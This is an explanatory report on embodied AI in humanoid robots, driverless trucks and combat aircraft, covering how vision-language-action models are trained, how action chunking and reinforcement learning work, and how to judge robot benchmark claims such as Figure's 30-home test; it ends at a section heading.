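# Smarter-than-human AI in physical machines: building, testing and controlling humanoid robots, driverless trucks and autonomous combat aircraft

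## What is being built, and why AI is being given bodies

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a humanoid robot, an assembly-line arm, a driverless truck or a combat aircraft. Industry more often uses the term physical AI, and the two terms overlap almost completely. *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats physical AI as the slightly wider term because it also includes software that reasons about the physical world without having a body.

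Work on such machines now runs alongside a more ambitious effort to build smarter-than-human AI, which would outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Several laboratories have this goal, but none has shown that it has achieved it. Much of the writing on the subject uses a related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), for AI that can apply what it has learned to new tasks and settings about as well as a person can.

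### Fixed movements and chosen ones

A human shape is a poor guide to what a machine can do. In *Embodied AI*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on China's programme, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) point out that many humanoids do little more than sit at a reception desk and wave, while a drone that looks nothing like a person may perceive, decide and adapt. The International Federation of Robotics doesn't count drones or driverless cars as robots, so its statistics can't be used to track driverless trucks or autonomous aircraft.

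Machines can usefully be distinguished by how their next movement is decided. In automation, a person decides it in advance. An older industrial arm repeats a path that a programmer entered, and it has little sensing apart from the encoders that track the angle of each joint. If a car door hangs ten centimetres out of place, the arm will still weld where the door should have been.

An autonomous machine chooses its movements as it acts. Zhu Mingxuan, who leads robot AI development at the Chinese company JoyIn Technology, described an example in Arab News' *China's robot makers have mastered the moves*. A robot kept failing to put headphones into a cupboard beyond its reach. After engineers showed it videos of people managing the task, the robot pushed a box towards the cupboard and tried to step onto it. The videos presumably supplied the idea, but Zhu said the robot tried a different behaviour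 each time.

Engineers call the learned function behind such behaviour a policy. It repeatedly takes what the machine senses (camera images, joint angles, forces at the fingertips) and produces the next movement. On video, a robot running a policy can look the same as one under teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, either to get the job done or to record examples for training a policy. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), most robots still run pre-programmed sequences or depend on teleoperation, and do narrow, repetitive work. Parada heads robotics at Google DeepMind and has an interest in promoting a replacement for these methods, but VerWey gives much the same account without having a replacement to offer.

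### Two lines of work, and where they meet

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, and train them mainly on text, images and code. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent composite of many tests, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. *AI #195*, from the newsletter writer Zvi, put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra three points behind. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer through its screen, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A mathematician at Anthropic says that he and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Ars Technica judged that the proof "seems to be solid",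 according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

People disagree about whether this amounts to human-level intelligence. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in September as the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), and OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says that the November version surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that the model has very high intelligence but "very low wisdom", solving extremely hard problems and then misjudging what the user wanted. A chat user can rephrase the request after such a misjudgement, but a robot arm will already have moved something.

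Makers of robots, vehicles and aircraft are replacing hand-written control software with learned policies. Their work and the laboratories' work are converging on the vision-language-action model, or VLA, a policy that takes camera images and a worded instruction and outputs motor commands. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer explain that developers typically start with a large language model and add modules for seeing and acting. The humanoids that the Chinese maker UBTech put to work as a team in Zeekr's electric-car factory in March 2025 ran on a model derived from DeepSeek R1, a language model released two months earlier. Unitree, another Chinese maker, has tried OpenAI's GPT-6 on its robots, and its founder, Wang Xingxing, calls the results encouraging.

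If that route works, every advance in general models will also improve robots to some degree. Software companies and robot makers have started to move into each other's business. In 2024 OpenAI invested in the humanoid maker Figure AI as part of a $675 million round. A year later Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, ended the collaboration. Infobae's *Sam Altman confirma que OpenAI creará un robot humanoide* (2026) reports that he argued Figure could not outsource its AI, just as it could not outsource its hardware. OpenAI now plans to make its own robots.

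### Who is racing, and for what

Google DeepMind has stated the largest aim. In July 2026 it released Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that Parada calls a milestone towards "solving AGI in the physical world". The company supplies the model and relies on partners such as Apptronik and Boston Dynamics for the bodies.

OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2020, reasoning that it could reach general intelligence faster without robots, and reportedly reopened it in early 2025. At the end of May 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised for engineers in hardware, systems, operations and machine learning (Ticong, 2026, *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*). In the near term, OpenAI wants robots that help specialists build infrastructure, and in the long term "everyone having a personal robot doing anything they need", according to The Decoder's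 *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*. Altman has since confirmed that one of the robots will be a humanoid. He expects "a cool demo in 2027" but no robots walking the streets until a few years after that, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*.

Tesla wants its humanoid, Optimus, to take over work that is unsafe, repetitive or boring. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has told G20 leaders that a billion robots could be operating within ten years. UNIAN's *У кожної людини має бути власний робот*, citing Forbes, puts worldwide shipments of humanoids in the first half of 2026 at just over 19,000. If Musk meant humanoids, manufacturers would have to make an average of 100 million a year, about 2,600 times the present rate and roughly the number of vehicles the world produces annually.

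Nvidia and Meta release open models for robots in the hope, VerWey writes, that other developers will build on their software, as happened with CUDA, the toolkit that tied a generation of programmers to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia expects "everything that moves" to be an autonomous robotic system in the near future. The US Air Force has the narrower aim of developing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly beside piloted fighters and add to their numbers at a lower price per aircraft.

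All of them are continuing while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in essays for pacing frontier AI. Zvi's *AI #197* noted the second of these essays in December.

### Embodied AI as Chinese state strategy

Beijing's interest in embodied AI grew out of an economic doctrine. The 2008 financial crisis convinced Xi Jinping and his party that a country should not rely too heavily on finance and digital platforms, and since 2012 he has called for digital technology to serve the "real economy" of goods and essential services. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer argue that when DeepSeek R1 appeared in January 2025, the leadership probably concluded that Chinese AI was mature enough to move into the real economy. Two months later, the government's annual work report listed embodied AI among the industries of the future, alongside quantum technology and 6G. The party's Central Committee then recommended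 it as a driver of growth for the 15th Five-Year Plan.

Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer find five goals in China's official and semi-official texts. The two domestic goals are to raise productivity and to support an ageing population with robots that do hazardous jobs and help care for old people. The third is to give the military machines that adapt on the battlefield. The fourth is exports, which could make other countries depend more deeply on Chinese robots than they have on Chinese solar panels. The fifth is AGI, which some influential Chinese scholars expect to reach through robots.

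China is following its old method of letting localities experiment and then scaling up what works. Beijing's city government has concentrated on chips and set up a fund of 100 billion yuan (about $14.3 billion) for AI and robotics over fifteen years. Shanghai has concentrated on hardware components, Guangdong and Zhejiang on humanoids, and Hubei on smart vehicles. China developed electric cars this way, and rivalry between provinces produced enormous waste and overcapacity but also an industry that leads the world. Local governments carry more debt now than they did then, so a second round may be harder to pay for.

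Even so, Chinese embodied-AI companies raised 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, Arab News reports. Chinese makers accounted for over 97% of the humanoids in the Forbes count. CBS News' *Inside China's relentless race to develop humanoid robot helpers* describes a push to make humanoid helpers a common home appliance. China leads in robot bodies, but American companies are ahead in some of the most advanced robot AI, and US export controls keep Chinese developers short of the chips they need to train their own. "The brain is indeed the weakest link," says Gao Yang, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Spirit AI.

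### The reasons for wanting bodies

The most common argument from employers is that they can't find enough workers. The International Road Transport Union, cited in Hudson Institute's *Embodied AI*, counted a worldwide shortage of three million truck drivers in 2024, and warehouses and docks also struggle to hire. VerWey adds that manufacturing and health care are short of workers too, and that thousands of Americans die at work each year, some of them in jobs a robot could do. There is evidence that the demand is real. Researchers at MIT and Boston University found that countries whose workforces age faster invest more in robotics, led by Germany, Japan and South Korea.

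Another reason is the potential size of the market. Morgan Stanley expects annual sales of humanoids to grow from tens of millions of dollars to $5 trillion by 2050. Assuming sales of $50 million in 2026, that would require growth of about 60% a year for 24 years. Humanoid shipments rose 272% year on year in early 2026, but from a very small base, and hardly any industry has sustained 60% annual growth for a quarter of a century.

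Armed forces have a more specific reason to put AI in machines. An enemy can disable a remotely controlled drone by jamming its radio link, but a machine that chooses its own manoeuvres can carry on. *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, makes this case for embodied AI, and other Chinese military writers imagine humanoids drawing fire away from soldiers in street fighting. In exercises, China has shown more modest machines, such as a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back. The Hudson Institute, in a report that argues for beating China, says the United States and China are both training drones to strike autonomously, but concedes that today's attack drones depend mainly on human guidance.

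The remaining motive is a theory of intelligence. Zhang Bo, a professor at Tsinghua University, argues that language models laid a foundation for AGI, but that only systems that act on the physical world and learn from the results will cover the full range of human abilities. OpenAI acted on roughly the opposite theory when it closed its robotics division. Models without bodies have since reached the scores given above, which favours OpenAI's view. But those scores don't refute Zhang's claim about the full range of abilities, because a model that can help with the Riemann hypothesis may still be unable to wire a battery pack. The stronger claim that physical experience would also improve a model's reasoning on tasks that don't involve a robot rests so far more on argument than on experiment.

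### Why the robots may be late

VerWey calls the gap between impressive demonstrations and millions of affordable, independent robots "enormous". New installations of industrial robots fell worldwide from 2023 to 2024, despite the enthusiasm. Machines that are good at handling boxes and car parts fail with cloth. Some humanoids can finish a half marathon, though fewer than 30% of the entrants did in Beijing in April 2025, some with human help. Humanoids still struggle to get down a street on their own. VerWey's statement in February that they could not manage dexterous tasks is now dated. By November Google DeepMind was showing a humanoid that ties a bow, although this was a company's demonstration, the kind of evidence he warns about.

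People inside the industry have doubts too. Gill Pratt, who runs the Toyota Research Institute, thinks only half of the robot "brain" exists, the fast half that recognises patterns and reacts, and that disillusionment may follow unless developers also solve reasoning. Musk himself predicted an "agonizingly slow" start for Optimus and Tesla's driverless Cybercab, according to a January report (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*). UNIAN reported that by September Tesla was putting off mass production of Optimus because its engineers could not get the hands right.

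How long the delay lasts depends on what counts as arrival. Wang Xingxing would declare robotics' "ChatGPT moment" when robots complete 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar environments from spoken instructions, and he thinks the next generation of OpenAI's models could bring it. If a household gave a robot 20 jobs a day (again an assumption), one that just met Wang's standard would fail at four of them each day, and in one home in five it might do worse. The robotics consultant Georg Stieler accepts that the optimists may be right about demonstrations, but he would add "years, not months" before customers can rely on the machines. Even in narrow, repeated factory work, the remaining failures are slow to eliminate. Google DeepMind reports 96% success for its newer Gemini Robotics 2.5 in Mercedes-Benz plants, and its director Kanishka Rao expects the remaining 4% to be difficult, according to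 UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*.

### Four questions for any such machine

Someone has to decide how much supervision to remove from each machine, and forecasts for 2050 are of little help with that. The decision depends on what the machine can do, where it may do it unattended, who can stop it and whether they would notice in time, and what happens if they cannot. Zhu described a robot's attempts to put headphones in a cupboard. Judging its ability requires knowing how many attempts succeeded without anyone steering. A robot that climbs on boxes also poses different risks in a flat with a toddler than in a laboratory. The options for stopping a machine safely depend on its body. Cutting the power usually makes a factory arm safe, but it makes a humanoid fall over, and an aircraft cannot simply stop where it is.

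## Training a model to move a machine

A robot trained from nothing would have to learn what a cup is as well as how to grip one. Developers therefore start with a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from internet images and text to answer questions about pictures. They train it further on recordings of robots at work until it puts out motor commands, which makes it a vision-language-action model (VLA). Google introduced this method in July 2023 with a model called RT-2, according to Kadam and Parsa's *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 89 works. The largest RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network. Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion, and many run on a single desktop graphics card.

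The new part that produces movements starts with random settings, and its early error signals can spread back into the original model and damage what it had learned. A robot that moves smoothly but picks up the wrong object may have this problem. One remedy, called knowledge insulation, blocks those signals while the original model learns from a simplified version of the same movements.

Web knowledge also helps less than the recipe's popularity suggests. Physical Intelligence, an American company, trained versions of its π0.5 model leaving out different sources of data. Data from other robots and other rooms was important for success in homes new to the robot. Web data helped mainly with objects missing from the robot recordings, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. This weakens the hope that better chatbots will automatically lead to better robots, at least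 for models of this design.

### Where the movement data come from

Teleoperation produces the most faithful recordings of a new skill. A computer stores the camera images, joint positions and commands while a person operates the robot. Physical Intelligence trained its first model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot data, and LingBot-VLA, an open model, was trained on about 20,000. Assuming a usable hour costs $60 for the operator, the robot and the time spent resetting the scene, 10,000 hours cost $600,000. A well-funded company can afford that, but long tasks require many hours of data. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 102 hours of demonstrations for brewing tea alone.

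Video of people is far more plentiful than robot data. The model GR-2 began its training with 38 million clips, and Nvidia added 20,000 hours of first-person video to its humanoid model GR00T N1.7. But video contains no motor commands, and human hands differ from robot grippers. One workaround is to train a network to compress the change between two frames into a short code, called a latent action. A second, small network then learns from a modest amount of robot data to translate these codes into motor commands. Since pixels don't record how hard a hand squeezed, video is probably more useful for learning the order and shape of movements than for learning force.

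Simulated robots can practise day and night without breaking anything. Qwen-VLA's training data included 7.2 million simulated trajectories. But simulators only approximate friction, cloth and liquids, and few developers measure how well success in simulation predicts success on a real robot. The remaining source of training data is a fleet of robots already at work. Its recordings come from the kind of machine the model will control, in the place where that machine will work, and they include failures, which demonstrators normally leave out.

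| Source | Cost of another hour | Reported volume | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High: an operator and a robot | 10,000 to 20,000 hours | High: real commands on a real robot |
| Video of people | Low | 20,000 hours; 38 million clips | Real scenes, but no motor commands and a different body |
| Simulation | Very low once someone has built the scene | 7.2 million trajectories | Exact commands, approximate physics |
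| Deployed fleet | Supervision, and the damage from mistakes | About 60 robot-hours in a four-hour session with 16 robots | Highest: the same robot, task and place |

Hours alone are a poor measure of training data. The paper on RT-1, the predecessor of RT-2, found that variety mattered more than volume, and Physical Intelligence later gathered recordings in about 100 homes for π0.5. More hours still help, though. LingBot-VLA kept improving as its training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

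A policy can also learn to rely on the wrong cues, even from good recordings. If it is trained on a long stretch of past images, it may use cues that happen to accompany the correct movement but don't cause it. Partly for this reason, most VLAs use only current observations. As a result, the robot has no memory and may search the same drawer twice.

### Turning the output into movement

RT-2 produces a movement as a language model produces text, one token (unit of output) at a time. Its developers divided the range of each hand coordinate into small steps and gave each step a token. This requires no change to the model, but it is slow. An arm and gripper that take seven numbers 50 times a second need 350 tokens per second of movement, while the largest RT-2 could produce only one to three movements a second. A later method, FAST, first compresses the movement with the same mathematics that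 JPEG uses for pictures, and cuts training time by up to a factor of five.

Training the network to predict the numbers directly is faster still, but it can fail when demonstrators disagree. If half of them steer left around a bottle and half steer right, the network can learn the average path, which hits the bottle.

Diffusion avoids the averaging. Developers add random noise to the demonstrated movements and train the network to remove it. When the robot has to act, its computer starts from pure noise and removes it over several rounds until a complete movement remains. Depending on the starting noise, that movement may be a path to the left of the bottle or to the right.

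Flow matching, the usual choice in leading systems, works in a similar way with a simpler training target. For each demonstrated movement, the training program draws some random noise and a number *w* between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

mixture = (1 − *w*) × noise + *w* × movement

The network receives the mixture, the value of *w*, the camera images and the instruction. It has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the movement:

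target = movement − noise

Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and this target. Suppose that for one joint the noise is −0.4 and the demonstrated value is 0.6. At *w* = 0.25 the mixture is −0.15, and the correct prediction is 1.0. To produce a movement, the computer starts from fresh noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the predicted direction. If it starts at −0.4, ten steps of 0.1 bring it to 0.6.

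### Chunks of movement and the cost of delay

Suppose a model takes 0.3 seconds to answer while the robot's hand moves at 1 metre per second. The hand travels 30 centimetres before the answer arrives, so the answer is based on an outdated view of the scene. If the robot instead stopped to wait for each answer, and each answer contained a single movement lasting a thirtieth of a second, it would spend only 10% of its time moving.

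Most VLAs for handling objects therefore produce a short run of future movements, called an action chunk. Wang and colleagues' robots receive 30 movements at a time and perform 30 a second, so each chunk lasts one second. With the same 0.3-second delay, a robot that stops between chunks would be moving 77% of the time. If it requested the next chunk while nine movements remained, it would not have to stop. Chunks also reduce compounding error, in which a small mistake puts the robot in a situation that the training data didn't cover, leading to a larger mistake.

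Working in chunks makes the robot slower to react when the scene changes. Suppose someone moves the cup just after the camera takes a picture. The next picture comes a second later, and the new chunk 0.3 seconds after that. In those 1.3 seconds, a hand at full speed could travel 1.3 metres, farther than many arms can reach. If the computer takes a new picture as soon as each chunk arrives, the longest delay falls to 0.6 seconds, in which the hand could travel 60 centimetres. But the new chunk may not continue smoothly from the old one, in which case the robot jerks as it switches.

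Real-time chunking removes the jerk. It treats the nine movements the robot will make before the answer arrives as fixed, and generates the rest of the new chunk to continue from them. The robot still has to make those nine movements, and the hand still travels 30 centimetres. Shortening that distance requires a faster model, a separate controller that can interrupt the chunk, or a slower hand, which would travel 7.5 centimetres at 0.25 metres per second.

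### Slow planning and fast control

A model that can plan how to tidy a room is usually too slow to control a robot's fingers. Google DeepMind therefore divides the work in Gemini Robotics 2 between two main models. The reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"), breaks a request into steps, passes them to the action model, a VLA, and uses camera images to check whether each step has succeeded. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, developers can set up the VLA as one of the tools the reasoning model can call. Google DeepMind had already combined planning and action this way in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), where a robot could also search the web.

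In Parada's example, the instruction is "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The Apollo 2 humanoid walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin. The action model controls the whole body throughout, including the 22 joints of a five-fingered hand. For longer jobs, the reasoning model keeps track of the sequence over several minutes and hundreds of decisions.

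The large network in the first Gemini Robotics, from 2025, ran in a data centre and responded in under 0.16 seconds. The whole loop, including a smaller part that ran on the robot, took about a quarter of a second, close to the 0.3 seconds assumed above. Chunks allowed the system to command the motors 50 times a second. In Nvidia's GR00T N1, the vision-language part runs 10 times a second and the action part 120 times.

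Dividing the work also makes failures easier to trace, provided the planner passes on its steps in words. The planner is probably at fault if the robot performs the wrong step well, while the VLA or the hardware is probably at fault if the robot fumbles the right step. Many humanoids also have a separate controller for balance, which can be far smaller. One such controller, SONIC, has at most 42 million parameters and learned from 700 hours of human motion capture.

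For workplaces that can't depend on a network connection, Google DeepMind offers a third model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which runs on the robot's own hardware and controls two-armed machines. Developers adapt it to an unfamiliar robot by recording that robot doing the tasks and training the model further on the recordings. Parada says this takes a few hours and typically fewer than 200 examples.

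A model adapted to a new robot can still fail often. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model's success rate with the most data was 53.3% on one new robot, the SO101, and 75.6% on another, the Dexmate. These are large improvements on the previous version's 6.7% and 33.3%, but a robot that fails at a quarter to a half of its tasks still needs someone beside it. Google DeepMind also warns that the model has limited ability to handle unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints. Generalist's *GEN-1* claims an average success rate of 99% with an hour of robot data for each result, but this is the company's own figure and covers what it calls "simple physical tasks". On harder tasks, The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* concluded from Google DeepMind's own figures that robots running Gemini Robotics 2 were still slow and clumsy.

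In autumn 2026 Google released two general models that take a different approach, Gemini 4 Argon in October and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in November. Each controls robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running a control program, so neither is a VLA. Kumari (2026) reports in *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen AI model* that Google built Argon for complex reasoning and longer tasks and Hydrogen for speed. Kadam and Parsa left both models' results out of their survey because Google had not published the methods. An engineer can read a program before it runs, but nobody can usefully read the billions of parameters in a VLA. Code is probably better suited to moving boxes than to tying knots, where the right movement depends on how the string lies.

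### Improving the policy through real trials

A policy trained only on demonstrations does not learn from its own failures. Reinforcement learning lets it do so by giving it a reward when a trial succeeds. A single reward at the end of a five-minute task gives little information about which of several thousand movements led to success, so developers also train a value function, a network that estimates at each moment how likely the trial is to succeed. If the estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.55 during a chunk, that chunk has an advantage of 0.15, meaning it went better than expected. An estimate that stays flat while the robot keeps moving suggests that the robot is stuck.

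In 2025, Physical Intelligence used this method, which it called RECAP, to train π\*0.6. The training data included demonstrations, the robot's own trials and corrections by experts. The policy takes the advantage as an extra input, so it can learn from poor movements without learning to copy them. The company used the model to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. Kadam and Parsa report that on the hardest of these tasks, the robot's output per hour more than doubled and its failure rate fell by roughly half.

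Physical Intelligence extended the idea with π0.7, released in April 2026. The company labels each recording with how the attempt went, so the model can improve from failed attempts that it might otherwise imitate. It also gives the policy a picture of what the scene should look like next. The company reports that π0.7 folded laundry using a type of robot for which it had no laundry examples.

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, moved this training onto a working fleet. They first trained π0.5 on 337 hours of demonstrations, then applied reinforcement learning to 652 hours of data that also included earlier trials and deliberate exploration of failures. Finally, they had 16 two-armed robots work on eight tasks for four hours, which produced about 60 robot-hours of new experience. Operators corrected the robots when necessary. A central computer trained one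 shared policy on both old and new recordings and sent updates to the robots as they worked.

The final policy averaged 95% across the eight tasks, compared with 76% for imitation alone and 88% for the team's method before the fleet trials. Two rival methods, RECAP and HG-DAgger, each reached 85%. In HG-DAgger, people take over during trials and the policy learns to imitate their corrections. The team ran both rivals itself and had to adapt RECAP to learn eight tasks at once, so the gain over its own earlier policy is firmer evidence than the lead over RECAP.

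The 95% combines strict success rates with scores that include partial credit. On four grocery-stocking tasks, the team counted only complete successes, and the policy averaged 99%. The other four tasks were making tea, making juice, making cocktails and packing shoes, each of which usually took three to five minutes. Evaluators scored these step by step, with half credit for a minor flaw or a single retry, and the policy averaged 91%. If a drink took seven steps and every lost point came from an independent failure, the robot would finish only about 52% of its drinks (0.91⁷), but it could have finished them all if it lost points only through half credits for clumsy but completed steps.

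The policy also trained on the same eight tasks that the team later tested it on, so the result is evidence that a fleet can improve at tasks it has trained on, but not that it can perform new ones. The reward depended only on finishing the task, so a robot that knocked something over while successfully making tea received the same reward as one that didn't. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly account for safety.

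Retraining also takes time. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLRLA* that collecting enough trials takes tens of minutes to hours and a good deal of human effort. They leave the trained model unchanged during use and add a module that stores recent attempts and their rewards, so that the next attempt can differ from one that failed. On 12 simulated tasks, this raised π0.5's average success rate from 50.9% to 63.4%. On the six tasks the module was not trained on, the gain was smaller, from 53.3% to 60.6%, about the same as conventional reinforcement learning achieved.

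### World models

A VLA outputs a movement based on what the camera shows now, while a world model predicts what the camera will show after a movement. Developers usually build a world model from a video generator, which has learned from large amounts of footage how scenes change. A world-action model is a single network that predicts both the coming images and the robot's movements. Some researchers expect this design to replace the VLA.

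The UniWAM paper, which describes one such model, argues that a VLA learns physics only from robot recordings, which are scarce, because its vision-language model was trained on images with text. A video model has been trained on many more examples of things falling, sliding and spilling. The best evidence for this view is DreamZero, which learned from about 500 hours of varied robot recordings, a twentieth of the amount used for π0. The DreamZero paper reports more than twice the average task progress of leading VLAs on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar places. Its developers also adapted the model to a new robot with 30 minutes of unstructured recordings. Nvidia has since previewed a successor to its GR00T models that is based on DreamZero.

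A video generator, however, has not learned to follow or reason about language, and generating images takes a lot of computing. DreamZero has 14 billion parameters, and its developers had to make it 38 times faster before it could control a robot at about seven decisions a second. A world model can also help a VLA without replacing it. In π0.7, a small world model generates the picture of the intended next scene. The DreamGen project used a video model to generate artificial training examples. A humanoid learned 22 new behaviours from them, although its operators had demonstrated only one task.

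Kadam and Parsa expect the strongest systems to combine both kinds. So far, the evidence for using world models to assist is more varied than the evidence for using them as replacements, since the strongest result for replacement comes from DreamZero's own developers. The two designs also start from different pretrained networks and usually learn from different recordings, which makes it hard to tell how much predicting the future contributes. To find out, researchers would need to compare two versions of one model, trained on the same recordings with and without the prediction and given the same time to answer. Such comparisons are still rare.

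## Measuring what a robot can do

Comparing two ways of training a robot requires a fair test, as does deciding whether it can do a job unsupervised. Most public evidence of what robots can do is video. Figure AI filmed its humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher with a model called Helix 02. The robot performed 61 actions in a row over four minutes without human help, and closed a drawer with its hip. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts. The robot can evidently do the whole job, but it may have failed many times before the take Figure released.

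### Seven questions about a robot claim

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, judges autonomous robots on how often they fail and in what ways, their speed relative to a person, their cost, and how well they work in new places and with new objects. It leaves out scripted and teleoperated machines. Readers can assess a company announcement on many of the same points by asking seven questions in order.

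1. Was anyone teleoperating the robot? If so, the result mainly measures the operator's skill and the robot's hardware. Products raise the same issue. Buyers of NEO, a $20,000 home robot from the company 1X, can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar tasks, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.
2. Did the robot have to finish the whole task? With partial credit, a robot that folds every towel and drops them all on the floor can still get a respectable score.
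3. Were the room and the objects new to the model? Success in a familiar kitchen may reflect memory of that kitchen.
4. How many trials did the testers run? Three successes out of three are compatible with a robot that fails half the time, since one such robot in eight would manage it.
5. How often did a person step in, and why? A robot that asks for help when it is unsure needs more interventions than one that guesses, but it probably breaks less.
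6. How long did the robot take compared with a person?
7. Who ran the test? A company testing its own product can choose easy tasks or stop when the numbers look good. It has less room to do so if it fixes the rules before the first trial.

### How small errors add up

A long task fails if any necessary step fails. If a task has *n* steps, and each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others, the chance of finishing is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

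chance of finishing = *p*ⁿ

A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of 20-step tasks (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step it finishes 82%, and to finish 95% it would need about 99.7% per step. Figure's dishwasher video shows 61 actions. A robot that got each one right 99% of the time would complete the whole sequence 54% of the time. At 95% per action it would succeed 4% of the time, and a film crew would need about 23 attempts, on average, to record one without an error.

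The formula leaves out recovery from failed steps. Suppose the robot notices every failed step and can try it once more, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step now succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the robot finishes 95% of its 20-step tasks instead of 36%. If it notices only half its failures, it finishes 59%. Better self-checking can therefore help as much as better hands, as long as the failure does no damage, as when the robot drops a towel rather than a glass.

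Current models are moderately good at tracking their own progress. Google had its planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, sort video frames into five levels of task completion. It chose the right level 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing. Some of its errors may be harmless, such as placing a frame at 41% completion one level too low. The model was better at finding the moment when something important happened, such as a cup becoming full. It was right in 91.3% of cases, with an average error of 0.96 seconds, long enough to overfill a cup.

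The steps in a real task also depend on one another. Bad lighting in one room can spoil every grasp there without affecting the next room. Failures then cluster in a few trials, so the robot finishes more tasks than the formula predicts from its average success rate per step.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure published a much more informative test of a newer model, Helix 2.5. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for the test. The robot's tasks were tidying up toys, folding towels and making beds, and it completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A version trained without Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of human behaviour, completed 35 trials. Figure's text gives this as 9%, but the counts in its chart, copied in PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), work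 out at 8.3%.

| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index | Implied success per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 81% → 94% |
| Towels | All four folded and in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 54% → 89% |
| Bed | Two pillows and two duvet corners in place, duvet smooth | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 58% → 91% |

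The last column applies the formula above in reverse, assuming 14 toys and independent items. It suggests that the robot handled toys more reliably than any other objects, and that toys were the lowest-scoring chore because there were more of them to get wrong. The eightfold rise in tidied rooms from Index could come from raising the success rate for each toy from 81% to 94%.

Figure gave no partial credit, and if a person had to intervene for safety, it stopped the trial and counted it as a failure. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the company fixed the scoring rules before it began and had evaluators score the runs blind. It collected no data in the 30 homes. It set the test objects aside beforehand and used an AI model, with human review, to check that none of them appeared in the data used to teach the chores.

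Figure made three versions of Helix 2.5, one for each chore, and trained each on recordings of that chore from other places. "Zero-shot" usually means that a model had no examples to learn from, but Figure uses it here to mean only that the homes and objects were new. The test is therefore little evidence of how the robot would handle a chore it wasn't trained on, such as clearing a table. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports that Figure also claims to have widened deployment thirtyfold, but the 30 is just the number of homes.

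The robot also had some help, and it was slow. In Figure's video, a person hands it the basket for the toys, according to 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Tidying that living room took about a minute and a half, and folding four towels took more than five minutes. Assuming a person could fold the towels in one minute, the robot takes at least five times as long. If it succeeds 62% of the time and failed attempts take as long as successful ones, it would average about eight minutes per finished set, and somebody would still have to deal with the failures.

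Figure ran the test itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results have not been independently peer reviewed. Adcock released four hours of video, far more than companies usually show. But 420 trials averaging two minutes would last 14 hours, so viewers have probably seen only a selection.

The comparison between the two versions is more convincing than the 56% alone. Both had the same design, recordings of the chores and scoring, so easy homes or toys would have helped both. The comparison is good evidence that recordings of people can improve a robot. It does not show whether the robot is ready for an occupied home with children and pets, and Figure says that it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

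### What 25 trials can show

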